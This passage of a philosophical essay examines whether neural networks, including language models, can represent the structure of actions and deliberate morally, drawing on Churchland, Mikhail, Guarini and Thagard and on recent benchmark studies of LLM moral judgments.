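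Guarini's weak standard suggests a stricter experiment. If a model contains the standard that deception counts against an act, then adding its direction for deception should consistently push the verdict towards "wrong", though perhaps by varying amounts, while random directions of the same size should not. The cases would have to include some in which deception might not count at all, such as a bluff in poker or a lie that keeps a birthday party secret. If the push disappeared or reversed in those cases, and researchers could state briefly what the cases had in common, the model would still have a surveyable standard with exceptions. If the reversals occurred in scattered cases with no common feature that researchers could state, Dancy's description would fit the model better than Guarini's.

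## Whether a network follows the structure of an action

A model could count deception against every act that involves it and still misjudge a lie by mistaking who lied to whom. The surgery network cannot avoid this mistake because its inputs record only whether there was an injury, consent and a deception, not who deceived whom. The input is (1, 1, 1) both for the patient whose surgeon lied to her and for a patient who gets her surgeon to operate by lying about having fasted. The network therefore gives both cases the same verdict, whatever its weights.

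The same difficulty underlies a general objection to moral network theory. Two acts can share all the same elements and differ only in who did what to whom, in what order, and whether the harm was a means to the agent's goal or a side effect. Moral verdicts often depend on these differences. If a network judges a case by the elements it shares with past cases, the network will miss them.

### Jack harms Jill, and Jill harms Jack

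Anyone who can understand the sentence "Jack harms Jill" can also understand "Jill harms Jack". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), called this property of thought systematicity and argued that neural networks cannot explain it. They contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist can learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps. Systematicity is easy to explain if thoughts have parts, as sentences do, because the two thoughts about Jack and Jill then consist of the same parts in different positions. But a network that has a pattern of activity for the first thought need not have one for the second.

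Adding roles to the network's features, so that "Jack harms Jill" becomes the set {Jack-agent, harms, Jill-patient}, solves the problem for one event but not for two. Suppose Jack hits Jill while Huey shields Dewey. The features are Jack-agent, Huey-agent, hits, shields, Jill-patient and Dewey-patient. A scene in which Jack shields Jill while Huey hits Dewey has the same features, so the network's input does not identify the attacker.

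A feature for each complete event, such as "Jack-hits-Jill", would remove the ambiguity, but a hundred people and fifty verbs would then need 100 × 99 × 50 = 495,000 features, where a language needs 150 words. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that even these features fail when one event explains another. "Jack hit Jill because Jill hit Jack" and "Jill hit Jack because Jack hit Jill" contain the same two events, but they differ in who started the fight.

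The argument also applies to creatures without language. Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that an animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square. Churchland's own example of moral skill without language has this kind of structure, because a chimpanzee that scolds a juvenile for stealing food from an infant has to register which of them took it from the other.

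The argument supports structured representations, but a mind can use these without storing any moral rules. For example, a lawyer who compares a new case with a precedent, matching buyer to buyer and seller to seller, relies on structure but may never state a rule. A defender of moral network theory could therefore accept structured prototypes and still deny that people reason from principles.

Understanding an action with either person in either role also does not guarantee moral concern for both. A slave owner could understand "the master beat the slave" and "the slave beat the master" equally well and think that only the second described a crime. Sometimes the verdict should change when the roles are swapped, as it should between a parent carrying a screaming child out of a shop and a child trying to drag a parent out. A good moral judge has to understand both arrangements and respond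 to the morally relevant differences between them.

### The two trolley trees

The legal scholar John Mikhail has given the most detailed account of what such structure might look like in moral judgment. His 2007 article *Universal moral grammar* compares moral judgment to grammar as Noam Chomsky understands it. Mikhail thinks that people apply moral rules, like the rules of grammar, without being aware of them. On his view, people are intuitive lawyers who readily see acts in terms that a court would recognise.

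His main examples are two trolley problems. In the switch case, a runaway train is about to kill five men, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the train is to throw a man off a bridge into its path. Either action saves five people and kills one, but people generally approve of turning the train and disapprove of throwing the man. In an early study with 40 participants, reported in Mikhail (2017), in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, the verdicts on the two cases differed far more than would be expected by chance (χ² = 29.0, p < 0.001). The participants had trouble explaining their verdicts, and one found it "amazing that I would not throw a person but would throw a switch".

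Mikhail represents each act as a tree. The simplified versions below run from what the agent does first, at the bottom, to the goal, at the top. Side effects branch off to the right. Battery is the legal term for harmful contact without consent.

```
SWITCH

End      the train does not kill the five
              ^
Means    turning the train -----> Side effects:
              ^                   the train hits the one man (battery)
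Means    throwing the switch      he dies (homicide)

FOOTBRIDGE

End      the train does not kill the five
              ^
Means    the train hits the man (battery) -----> Side effect:
              ^                                  he dies (homicide)
Means    throwing him off the bridge (battery)
              ^
Means    touching him (battery)
```

Two rules then determine the verdicts. The first prohibits intentional battery. The second, the principle of double effect, permits an act with a bad side effect if the agent does not intend the harm, the good outweighs the harm and no better option exists. In the switch case, the only battery is on a side branch, so the second rule can permit the act. In the footbridge case, three batteries are on the trunk, where each is a step towards the goal, so the first rule forbids the act.

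The man's death is a side effect in both trees. In the footbridge case, the plan depends on his body stopping the train, but it would still work if he survived. A rule against intending battery therefore separates the two cases, but a rule against intending death does not.

A defender of moral network theory can give the simpler explanation that throwing a man off a bridge looks like a typical assault and moving a lever does not. The psychologist Joshua Greene has a partly similar account. *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* (Demaree-Cotton and Kahane 2018) describes it as the view that much moral judgment comes from quick, alarm-like emotional reactions. The two trolley cases can't show which of these explanations is correct, because they differ in bodily contact as well as in structure.

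A better pair of cases would change only the structure of the action. Suppose five miners will drown unless an operator presses a button to close a floodgate. In one version, the closing gate crushes the arm of a sixth miner standing beside it. In the other, the gate's latch has failed, and the gate will stay shut only because the sixth miner's arm jams it. In both versions the operator presses the same button, the arm is crushed and the five survive, but only in the second is the injury on the trunk of the tree. If a judge's verdicts on the two versions differ, resemblance to a typical assault does not explain the difference well.

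Mikhail also holds that much of the moral grammar is innate, partly because he thinks children know more about right and wrong than their experience could have taught them. The evidence for a separate moral faculty in the brain is weak. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane report that moral judgment draws on many brain networks that people also use for memory, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, though some psychologists reply that a faculty need not have its own brain region. Little of this matters for artificial agents, because a language model is trained on more legal cases than any child has read and could have learned the trees from text even if people are born with them.

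### Carrying structure in weights

Paul Smolensky, one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's chief opponents, showed how a network can represent roles without a separate feature for every event. His method, the tensor product, multiplies the numbers that stand for a person by the numbers that stand for a role. Suppose Jack is (1, 2) and Jill is (3, 1), while the role of agent is (0.6, 0.8) and that of patient, the one acted upon, is (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each number for Jack by each number for the agent role gives (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6). Jill as patient is (2.4, −1.8, 0.8, −0.6). Adding the two gives the activity of four units:

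Jack harms Jill = (3.0, −1.0, 2.0, 1.0)

Jill harms Jack = (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4)

Without the roles, both sentences would be represented as Jack plus Jill, or (4, 3). The roles let later units recover the agent with their usual weighted sums. For the first sentence, 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.8 × (−1.0) = 1 and 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 2, which is Jack. The same weights applied to the second sentence give (3, 1), which is Jill. No single unit represents Jack or the role of agent.

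The four numbers can fill a role such as "means" in a larger structure, and representing them in that role takes eight units in this example. Each further level doubles the number of units, but Mikhail's trees have only a few levels. Distributed activity can therefore represent the structure of a trolley case, and the objection that networks are limited to unordered lists of features is mistaken.

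But these vectors were a deliberate choice, and nothing guarantees that training will find anything similar. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, note that Smolensky agreed that it takes considerable ingenuity to give a network what a symbolic system has almost automatically. They also stress that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically, but wanted to know why there are no minds that can think one thought but not others with related structure. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, puts the challenge as a dilemma: a network theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by building in a language of thought is no alternative to the classical view.

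The second half of the dilemma is less damaging to moral network theory than to a general theory of the mind. If a network contained something like Mikhail's trees, Churchland would have to give up the idea that a moral representation is nothing more than a position among prototypes. He could still claim that people learn moral skills from examples and seldom consult rules. Whether the network also contained Mikhail's two rules would be a separate question about how the trees lead to verdicts.

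### Tests of recombination

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni argued in *Nature* in 2023 that training alone could meet the challenge. As Goodale and Mascarenhas describe the work, they trained a transformer, the design behind most language models, on many tiny artificial languages. Some invented words stood for coloured discs, and others for operations on them. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. In each new language, the network saw one colour word only on its own and then had to interpret it alongside the operation words. Lake and Baroni reported that their best model was perfectly systematic.

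Goodale and Mascarenhas retested that model with the same example sentences but 100 new, randomly generated questions, and tried each question with every assignment of words to colours. The model answered 51 perfectly, made some errors on 24 and never answered the other 25 correctly. On one question its accuracy was 62% when the colour that had appeared only in isolation was green, and 16% when that colour was yellow. It had trained on operations that produced between two and eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat a disc once or nine times. When they trained a new version without any rules of length four, it couldn't reliably repeat a disc four times, although it had trained on rules of length three and five.

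They did not test people on the new questions, so the comparison with human performance rests on their expectation that people would do much better. That expectation is very plausible for repeating a disc four times. The results also come from a small, specialised network. They show that this training method leaves gaps, much like the sonar network's at unfamiliar angles, but they don't show that larger networks with broader training would have the same gaps.

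*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) takes a more favourable view. It agrees that new designs do not solve the problem by themselves, and that training on perfectly systematic data does not produce systematic behaviour. But it cites growing evidence of recombination in newer networks. It also argues that people rely on shortcuts too, so a network with some irregularities may describe them better than a perfect system of symbols. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) maintains that networks still lack human-like systematicity.

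Even perfect performance on coloured discs would answer only part of the objection. It would show that a network can work out who did what to whom in a new sentence, which current language models seem to do with little trouble in ordinary stories. Moral tests have to examine whether the network also uses that structure to reach a moral verdict.

### Trolley cases in language models

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) put both trolley cases to several OpenAI models in different wordings. GPT-4o, which answers without writing out intermediate reasoning, said no to pushing the man in 97% to 100% of its answers under all four wordings. In the switch case, it favoured saving the five every time when given a prompt that described the scenario. This is the usual human pattern, and it looks like sensitivity to Mikhail's trees.

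The answers to the switch case make that reading doubtful. One model answered "yes" under every wording, including one that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". Changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" lowered its rate of "yes" answers from 100% to 88%. If the model had computed its verdict from the structure of the act, its answer should have switched to "no" when the meanings were reversed, and the order of the words should have had no effect.

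The study also tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They endorsed pushing the man in 43% to 71% of their answers when the prompt described the dilemma, further from the usual human verdict than GPT-4o. Their answers also depended on word order. Reversing the options cut the model o3's refusal rate from 55% to 28% and raised its rate of "no" answers to 66%. Changing an answer because two words have switched places is an error on any moral theory. Endorsing the push is not itself a structural error, since a utilitarian can understand the tree and still think that only the number of deaths matters.

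Newer models can describe the structure in words. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five frontier models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer is that pushing the stranger would use him as a mere means, in contrast to redirecting an existing threat. The five models differ in their verdicts on the footbridge case and in the moral theories they appeal to. Claude's answer combines two distinctions. Harming as a means and creating a new threat occur together in these cases, but either can occur without the other. Philosophers have also written about trolley cases for decades, so a model could learn the standard explanation along with the standard verdict. The floodgate pair would be a harder test because the model would have to find the relevant structure in an unfamiliar story.

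### Acting and leaving things alone

Another structural difference is between causing an outcome and letting it happen. People tend to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared people with language models in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the comparison used 13 pairs of dilemmas and a few families of models, and that the models had a stronger omission bias than the people. Cheung and her colleagues also found that most of the models, unlike people, tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice.

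Lee and colleagues built a larger test with 218 pairs. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering on the road, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is there. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's instruction, and the question is whether to tell him to kill the deer. In the second, he is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer yes and then no, and someone who thinks it should live will answer no and then yes. Answering "no" both times means never intervening, so the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second. The table gives the share of pairs that received each kind of answer.

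| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome preferred in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Three of the model families came in two sizes (the number before the B in a model's name is its number of weights in billions). In each of these families, the larger model answered "no" to both questions less often than the smaller one. Gemini-2.0-Flash had the lowest rate, but it showed the opposite bias in 23% of pairs, answering "yes" to both questions.

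These rates overstate how common the problem is in moral questions generally. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer dilemmas as five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept those on which at least two of them consistently preferred opposite outcomes. The eight models answered "no" to both an average of about 30% of the time on these dilemmas, compared with about 17% on a random sample from the full pool. The study tested no people, so it cannot show whether 11% is better or worse than people would do.

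The design also can't distinguish a bias towards inaction from a bias towards the word "no", because "no" always means leaving things alone. Cheung and her colleagues' finding about "no" makes the second bias a serious possibility. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in some versions would separate the two, because inaction would then require a "yes".

Answering "no" to both versions is not always a mistake about structure either. The two versions do differ in structure, since the driver brings about the death in one and allows it in the other. Someone who holds that our duties not to interfere are much stronger than our duties to help could answer "no" to both on principle. That defence is hard to extend to another example in the study, where a model advises letting scheduled surgery proceed but advises against arranging the same surgery when nobody has scheduled it. The patient's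 condition and the risks are identical in both cases, and whether the surgery is already scheduled is a poor reason for giving opposite medical advice.

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt. On average, models answered "no" to both versions of a dilemma less often when they first reasoned step by step, or stated a relevant moral principle before applying it. They answered "no" to both more often when they had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, or when they were asked to imagine the mirror-image version. Imagining the mirror image should have been the most direct help to a judge who followed the structure of the action. The first two changes made answers more consistent overall but also increased the share of "yes" answers to both versions.

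### Context, and the difference that newer models make

A sound moral judge should ignore changes in wording but respond to changes in the facts. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) asked each question 60 times in six formats to average out the effects of wording and answer order. They then varied 302 dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the agent's family. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

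A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts similar in size to the models'. People shifted most when the victims became family (12.2 points), less when the suffering was made vivid (10.5), and least when the benefits were made explicit (8.3), whereas most models shifted most when the benefits were made explicit. Agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not predict agreement on the shifts. GPT-4o-mini matched the human verdict on 65% of the originals, but across dilemmas its shifts in the family version correlated with people's at only 0.28.

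Only the family version clearly changes a morally relevant relation between the people involved. The other two mainly draw attention to benefits or suffering that were already part of the situation, so some of the shift in both people's and models' judgments is a response to emphasis. None of the three versions changes a harm from a side effect into a means, so the study can't show whether models follow that part of Mikhail's tree.

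Some failures have become less common. Research in 2023 found that models were often close to evenly split on such dilemmas. In contrast, 19 of the 22 models in Sauter and Schirmer's study usually kept to the moral rule, and newer releases from most companies did so more firmly. Constant "no" answers are less common in larger models, and the recent Qwen3.5-9B gives them about half as often as older models of similar size. Newer models can also describe what is special about harming someone as a means.

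Every model in the table still answers "no" to both versions of some dilemmas, and Lee and colleagues found that five frontier models outside the table also did so more on the contested dilemmas than on random ones. Reasoning before answering has not reliably removed the influence of word order, as o3 shows. Such failures could be hard to notice in a care robot. One developer might have the software alert the daughter to a missed tablet unless the robot stops the message, and another might have it stay silent unless the robot sends one. If the robot declined to act in both cases, the daughter would be alerted only under the first design, so the developer's default setting would determine the outcome.

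## Whether a network can deliberate and change its verdict

A care robot that declines to act under either default setting treats the same situation in two opposite ways. A person who did this could notice the mismatch, ask whether the default setting justified the difference, and change her mind. Moral network theory best explains quick recognition, so it still needs to explain how a network could do the same.

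### Argument as a push from one prototype to another

Churchland explains moral argument using only prototypes and activation. He thinks people argue about morals by taking turns drawing attention to features that make the disputed case look like something they already agree about, and rarely by deducing conclusions from shared premises. Each tries to move the activity in the other's brain from the region around one prototype to the region around another.

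In the dispute over abortion, one side calls the early embryo a "mindless clutch of cells", without a nervous system or a will, and points out that nobody calls a newly planted acorn an oak tree. The other side calls the embryo a defenceless person and asks how ending its life could be acceptable when ending a newborn's is not, given that no clear line separates the two. These comparisons are useful because both sides already have settled views about acorns and newborns.

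Much real argument works this way, but so does much manipulation. An obvious objection is that Churchland has described persuasion rather than reasoning, because nothing in his account distinguishes a good argument from an effective one. In the recurrent version of the surgery network, raising the input for consent from 0.5 to 0.65 flipped the verdict on the half-sedated patient. The network's activity would be the same whether a nurse had reported that the patient was more alert than anyone thought or a lawyer had merely waved the consent form about, even though only the nurse would have given a reason to change the verdict.

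Churchland gives a partial answer. A prototype creates expectations, and when someone has misread a situation, those expectations fail one after another until her view of it suddenly changes. For example, a passer-by who mistakes a man kneeling on another man's chest for an attacker will be surprised when he asks her to call an ambulance. On this view, a good argument moves people to a prototype whose expectations are met. *Moral Epistemology Naturalized* (Campbell and Hunter, 2000) includes an exchange between Churchland and Andy Clark, in which Clark interprets Churchland in roughly this way. Clark supposes that the better prototype must be the one that helps people navigate social life better, though he remarks that Churchland says little about how moral debates end.

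That works when the disagreement is about facts. It helps little with abortion, because both sides can predict the embryo's development equally well and it will not surprise either of them.

### Clark and Churchland on moral talk

Clark mainly objects that Churchland neglects language, though he accepts that trained networks of nerve cells do the recognising. Churchland had described the rules people can state as a "pale and partial reflection" of their moral character. Clark replies that this is like calling a plough a pale reflection of a farmer's ability to farm, when the plough lets her work land she could not work with her hands.

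Words help people reach agreements. When people with different interests have to settle on a policy about euthanasia, they state their needs briefly, exchange proposals and revise them until most can accept the result. Words also help people learn. The poker hands 9-10-J-Q-K and 10-J-Q-K-A differ at every position, so a learner that compares them card by card will miss what they have in common. Once somebody labels both hands "straight", the likeness is easy to see. Clark thinks words such as "promise", "right" and "duty" similarly help people see patterns in social life that are otherwise hard to detect.

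Clark's best evidence comes from an experiment by Thompson and colleagues with chimpanzees. The chimpanzees learned to associate one plastic token with pairs of matching objects and another with pairs that did not match. They could then judge that two cups and two shoes show the same relation, although a cup looks nothing like a shoe. Chimpanzees without the token training could not learn this. Clark argues that a trained animal recalls the token for each pair and compares the tokens, which turns a hard comparison of relations into an easy comparison of objects.

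In his reply, "Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition", Churchland calls Clark's essay "a step forward from which there should be no retreat". He agrees that people use outside media for part of their thinking, as a child does when adding large numbers on paper. But he denies that thought is silent speech, since other social animals manage their social lives without language. He argues that people mostly turn to rules when something has gone wrong, and that even then a rule is useless to anyone who cannot already recognise the cases it covers.

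Churchland thinks the great benefit of written rules is that they outlast the people who wrote them, so a society can improve them. He compares the laws in Exodus, which let a master beat a slave senseless and contain nothing on the care of children, with the huge body of law in a modern country. He concludes that most moral progress is in institutions. He thinks the average North American today is probably little better morally than the average inhabitant of the ancient Levant.

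Campbell and Hunter let Clark respond last, in *Making Moral Space*. He agrees with most of Churchland's reply, including the claim that there has been moral progress, but he denies that dealing skilfully with other animals is enough to count as moral activity. A moral agent, he argues, must be able to give reasons for what it does and ask whether its own desires are acceptable. Similarly, Clark says, an animal that can tell more from less is not yet doing mathematics, because the concept of number depends on numerals. Churchland sees progress as success in handling an increasingly complicated society, while Clark sees it as greater sensitivity to other people's needs and reasons. Clark doubts that evidence alone could decide between these views, since the answer depends on which parts of moral practice matter most.

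The chimpanzee experiment shows that labels can extend what an animal learns, but not that morality requires them, and Clark offers it only as weak support. He has the better argument, though, about the difference between persuading and reasoning. A confidence trickster navigates social life superbly. If moral skill is that kind of navigation, the trickster has plenty of it, yet he plainly fails Clark's test of answering to the needs and reasons of others. Putting an argument into words also makes it easier to examine. If the lawyer has to write down why the consent form matters, a colleague can see that he has added no new fact about the patient.

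A robot that learned to cooperate from cameras and rewards alone could be a moral agent on Churchland's view, but not on Clark's unless it could also exchange reasons. A language model has moral vocabulary from the start, so it looks more promising on Clark's view than on Churchland's.

### Reviewing a first verdict by contrasting cases

Guarini's Moral Case Classifier gives its verdict on a case and stops. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) proposes that a second, slower process could take the classifier's hidden activity as input and review the verdict. Guarini has not built this process, but he describes what it would do with Thomson's violinist.

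Some people at first approve of disconnecting the violinist but condemn abortion after rape. When someone asks them to compare the two cases, they feel that the cases are alike and change one of their verdicts. Guarini explains this with two sets of reasons. One set is implicit in the quick sorting of cases, which places these two near each other. The other contains reasons people can state and argue about. People have only partial access to the implicit set, which is why the violinist argument can surprise them.

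The review compares two cases that seem alike but received different verdicts, and looks for a difference that would justify this. Under the requirement Guarini calls procedural coherence, anyone who grants that two cases are morally similar must either treat them alike or name a difference that outweighs the similarity. Someone who does neither violates this requirement but does not contradict herself, because approving of one act is logically consistent with condemning the other. There is nothing mystical about asking for the difference between two cases, though some theorists find this kind of reasoning suspicious. Guarini reports that Brewer called people "mystics" if they thought an argument from analogy could work without any deduction from a rule.

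A robot might keep the secret of a user who asked politely and report a user who swore at it. If the cases were otherwise the same, a review would find only the difference in manners and return one of the verdicts for reconsideration. This test gives Churchland's account some of the standard it lacked. The lawyer who waves the consent form fails it because his waving doesn't distinguish this patient from any other.

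Procedural coherence does not settle which verdict should change. Someone who comes to see the two cases as alike may decide that abortion after rape is permissible, or that she was wrong to let the violinist die. Guarini accepts that two people can be procedurally coherent and still disagree, if one thinks the differences outweigh the likeness. The reviewer must also already know that manners are a poor reason for breaking a confidence and that danger may be a good one. The review therefore relies on something like a contributory standard even if the quick verdicts did not rely on one, which is a difficulty for particularists.

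The robot would also need a way to act on the result. Changing its weights after every review would shift its verdicts on cases it had not reviewed, just as the correction about the deceived patient shifted the verdict on honest surgery. It would be safer to overrule the single verdict and wait to retrain until there were many examples.

### Networks whose units are considerations

The philosopher Paul Thagard developed a different kind of network that does weigh considerations openly. Each unit stands for a statement that a person could read, such as "missing this dose is dangerous". Positive links join statements that support each other, and negative links join statements that conflict. The network then searches for the most coherent way to accept some statements and reject the rest.

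The case of the tablets needs four statements:

- D: missing this dose is dangerous.
- P: the user's request for privacy is binding.
- T: the robot should tell the daughter.
- Q: the robot should keep quiet.

The weights in this example are invented. D supports T with a strength of 3, P supports Q with a strength of 2, and T and Q conflict with a strength of 4. Direct evidence, which the network always accepts, supports D with a strength of only 1, because the robot is unsure what the tablets are for, and P with a strength of 3, because the user made her request clearly. A supporting link adds its strength to the total if the network accepts both ends or rejects both, and a conflict adds its strength if the network accepts one end and rejects the other.

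The robot can accept or reject each of the four statements, which gives sixteen possible arrangements. If it tells the daughter, the best arrangement is to accept D, P and T and reject Q, which scores 1 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 11. If it keeps quiet, the best is to accept P and Q and reject D and T, which scores 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12, so the robot keeps quiet. Then a pharmacist confirms that the tablets are for a heart condition, and the evidence for D rises from 1 to 4. Telling the daughter now scores 14 and keeping quiet scores at most 13, so the verdict changes to telling her.

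Thagard's networks find such arrangements without listing them all. Each unit's activity rises when the units for statements that agree with its own are active, and falls when the units for conflicting statements are active. These adjustments repeat until the network settles, and the statements whose units end up active count as accepted. The result is usually good but may not be the best possible.

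The example also shows that a network can reject a fact because it doesn't fit a decision. Before the pharmacist's call, the network rejected the statement that there was any danger, instead of accepting it and judging that privacy mattered more. It did so because keeping quiet scores 12 with that rejection and only 10 without it. People do this too, and somebody who has decided to keep a secret often tells herself that no harm will come of it. Coherence therefore describes quite well how people make up their minds, but it is a poor guide to how they should, unless evidence has enough weight that it isn't rejected just to make the conclusion tidier.

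Guarini objects to using large-scale coherence as a standard for conscious reasoning. With 100 cases, he counts a million possible statements of the form "this case is more like that one than like the other". Checking the consistency of even 100 such statements by trying every combination of true and false would take about 10³⁰ steps, and the universe is only about 10¹⁷ seconds old. This overstates the problem for a machine, since a network that settles into a solution doesn't try every combination, and Guarini allows that machines need not share human limits. His better objection is that if a machine reported only that one set of verdicts was more coherent overall than another, it wouldn't explain why a particular case should go one way. To explain that to a judge, a lawyer needs a handful of precedents that the judge can survey.

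Thagard's networks consist of units and weighted links, but they are not examples of moral network theory. A designer chooses the statements and usually the weights, so the networks have no learned prototypes. They fit better as a model of the second process Guarini wanted, with a trained classifier supplying the considerations.

### Language models that write out their steps

A language model can both produce considerations and review them in text. A single forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much the model can work out before it produces the next piece of text. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit. If the model writes that the tablets are for the user's heart, that sentence becomes part of the input to every later pass and can make a sentence about the danger of silence more likely. The model's likely answer can therefore change even though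 its weights stay the same.

Developers strengthen this ability by having a model attempt many problems whose answers a program can check. Training then makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely, including steps that go back and correct an error. The result has a good deal in common with Clark's picture of words as fixed points around which thought can organise itself. (Whether the written steps are the real cause of a verdict is a separate matter, which bears on whether the agent acts for reasons.)

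Critics have often held that neural networks can only associate, producing an output because the input resembles past inputs paired with it. Mathematics now provides clear evidence against this. The invariant subspace problem, open for decades, is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) describes a five-page paper that Anthropic posted on December 2, signed by its model Claude. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

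The checker would reject any step that did not follow, so a proof of this kind can't consist of steps that merely resemble those in earlier proofs. If the network still produced each step by association, as a critic could insist, then association, repeated and written down, is enough for reasoning, and the criticism no longer identifies something networks can't do.

The proof shows much less about moral reasoning, because no program can check the argument about the violinist the way a proof checker checks a proof. A model that succeeds in mathematics may reason well or badly about morals.

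### Tests that grade the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) tests moral reasoning without requiring a particular verdict. It contains 1,000 dilemmas in which either a person wants advice or an AI agent has to decide for itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed every set. A criterion might require an answer to mention a certain person's interests or to explain how two considerations bear on each other. The criteria have weights from −3, for a serious fault, to +3, for something essential. A language model checked which criteria an answer met, and it agreed with human graders fairly well, with an F1 score of at least 76 out of 100.

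The researchers also checked whether the criteria favoured one side. Experts wrote good answers to 30 of the dilemmas, and other experts wrote equally careful answers arguing for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of answers scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be chance. These similar scores suggest that the criteria don't favour one side. They also mean that a model can score well below the maximum of 1 and still reason as well as an expert limited to about 500 words.

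The main results come from the thinking traces, or written steps, of 14 models. The table gives the share of criteria that they satisfied.

| What the criteria cover | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% to 69.1% |
| Clear and well-supported steps | 53.6% | 32.1% to 71.0% |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9% | 26.9% to 65.1% |
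| Helpful guidance | 50.1% | 27.0% to 71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% | 72.0% to 85.5% |

Models did best at avoiding harmful advice and worst at weighing considerations, the part of moral reasoning closest to deliberation. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to see that pupils who relied on the tutor might think less independently and so do worse in the next tournament. But a model can score well on avoiding harm just by giving little advice. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 82.5% of the criteria on harm but only 32.3% of those on helpfulness, and in its reasoning traces it often recommended a balanced compromise without working out what anyone should do.

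The ranking of the models is less trustworthy than the averages. The graders usually saw a generated summary of the trace for closed models, such as Gemini, but saw the trace itself for open models such as Qwen3, which did best at weighing. A longer text has more chances to meet a criterion, which probably helps explain why smaller models, which tend to write more, often beat larger ones from the same company. When the researchers adjusted the scores for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families they compared this way.

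*MoReBench* found almost no relation between these scores and scores on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, with correlations between −0.245 and 0.216. But with only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true one above 0.6, so the result doesn't rule out a substantial connection between skill in mathematics and moral reasoning.

On a smaller set of 150 dilemmas, models had to reason within a given moral theory. They averaged 65.9% for Kant's ethics and 64.8% for utilitarianism, but 58.0% for Aristotle's virtue ethics. The models did better with two theories that are easy to state as a principle than with the one that most resembles Churchland's view of morality as a trained skill. The researchers suggest that Kant and the utilitarians may simply be more common in the academic writing that models learn from.

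All these dilemmas came with most of the relevant facts already picked out. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that this spares the model much of the reasoning a person has to do. Someone who finds a person injured in the street, for example, has to notice the injury and ignore the day of the week. They ran two experiments in which six models from 2024 and 2025 and some members of the public responded to moral stories. One experiment used 12 published stories. The other used 12 new stories in which the important features lay among irrelevant details and the wording gave few moral cues. Nearly 600 people in each experiment compared the answers in pairs, without having to agree on a verdict.

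The researchers fitted the comparisons with the logistic formula developers use for reward models, replacing an answer's score with the answerer's skill. GPT-4o's skill at identifying relevant features in the published stories was 0.33 higher than the public's, so it should win s(0.33), or 58%, of such comparisons. The table gives the corresponding figure wherever the difference was statistically significant.

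| Model | Chance of beating the public's answer, published stories | Same, new stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On the new stories, no model was better than the public at identifying which features mattered, and three were worse. Claude and Gemini were also worse at judging how much each feature mattered. But the models did about as well as the public at giving reasons for the features they had found and at combining those reasons into a conclusion. Moral network theory would lead us to expect the opposite, since a trained network should be best at recognition.

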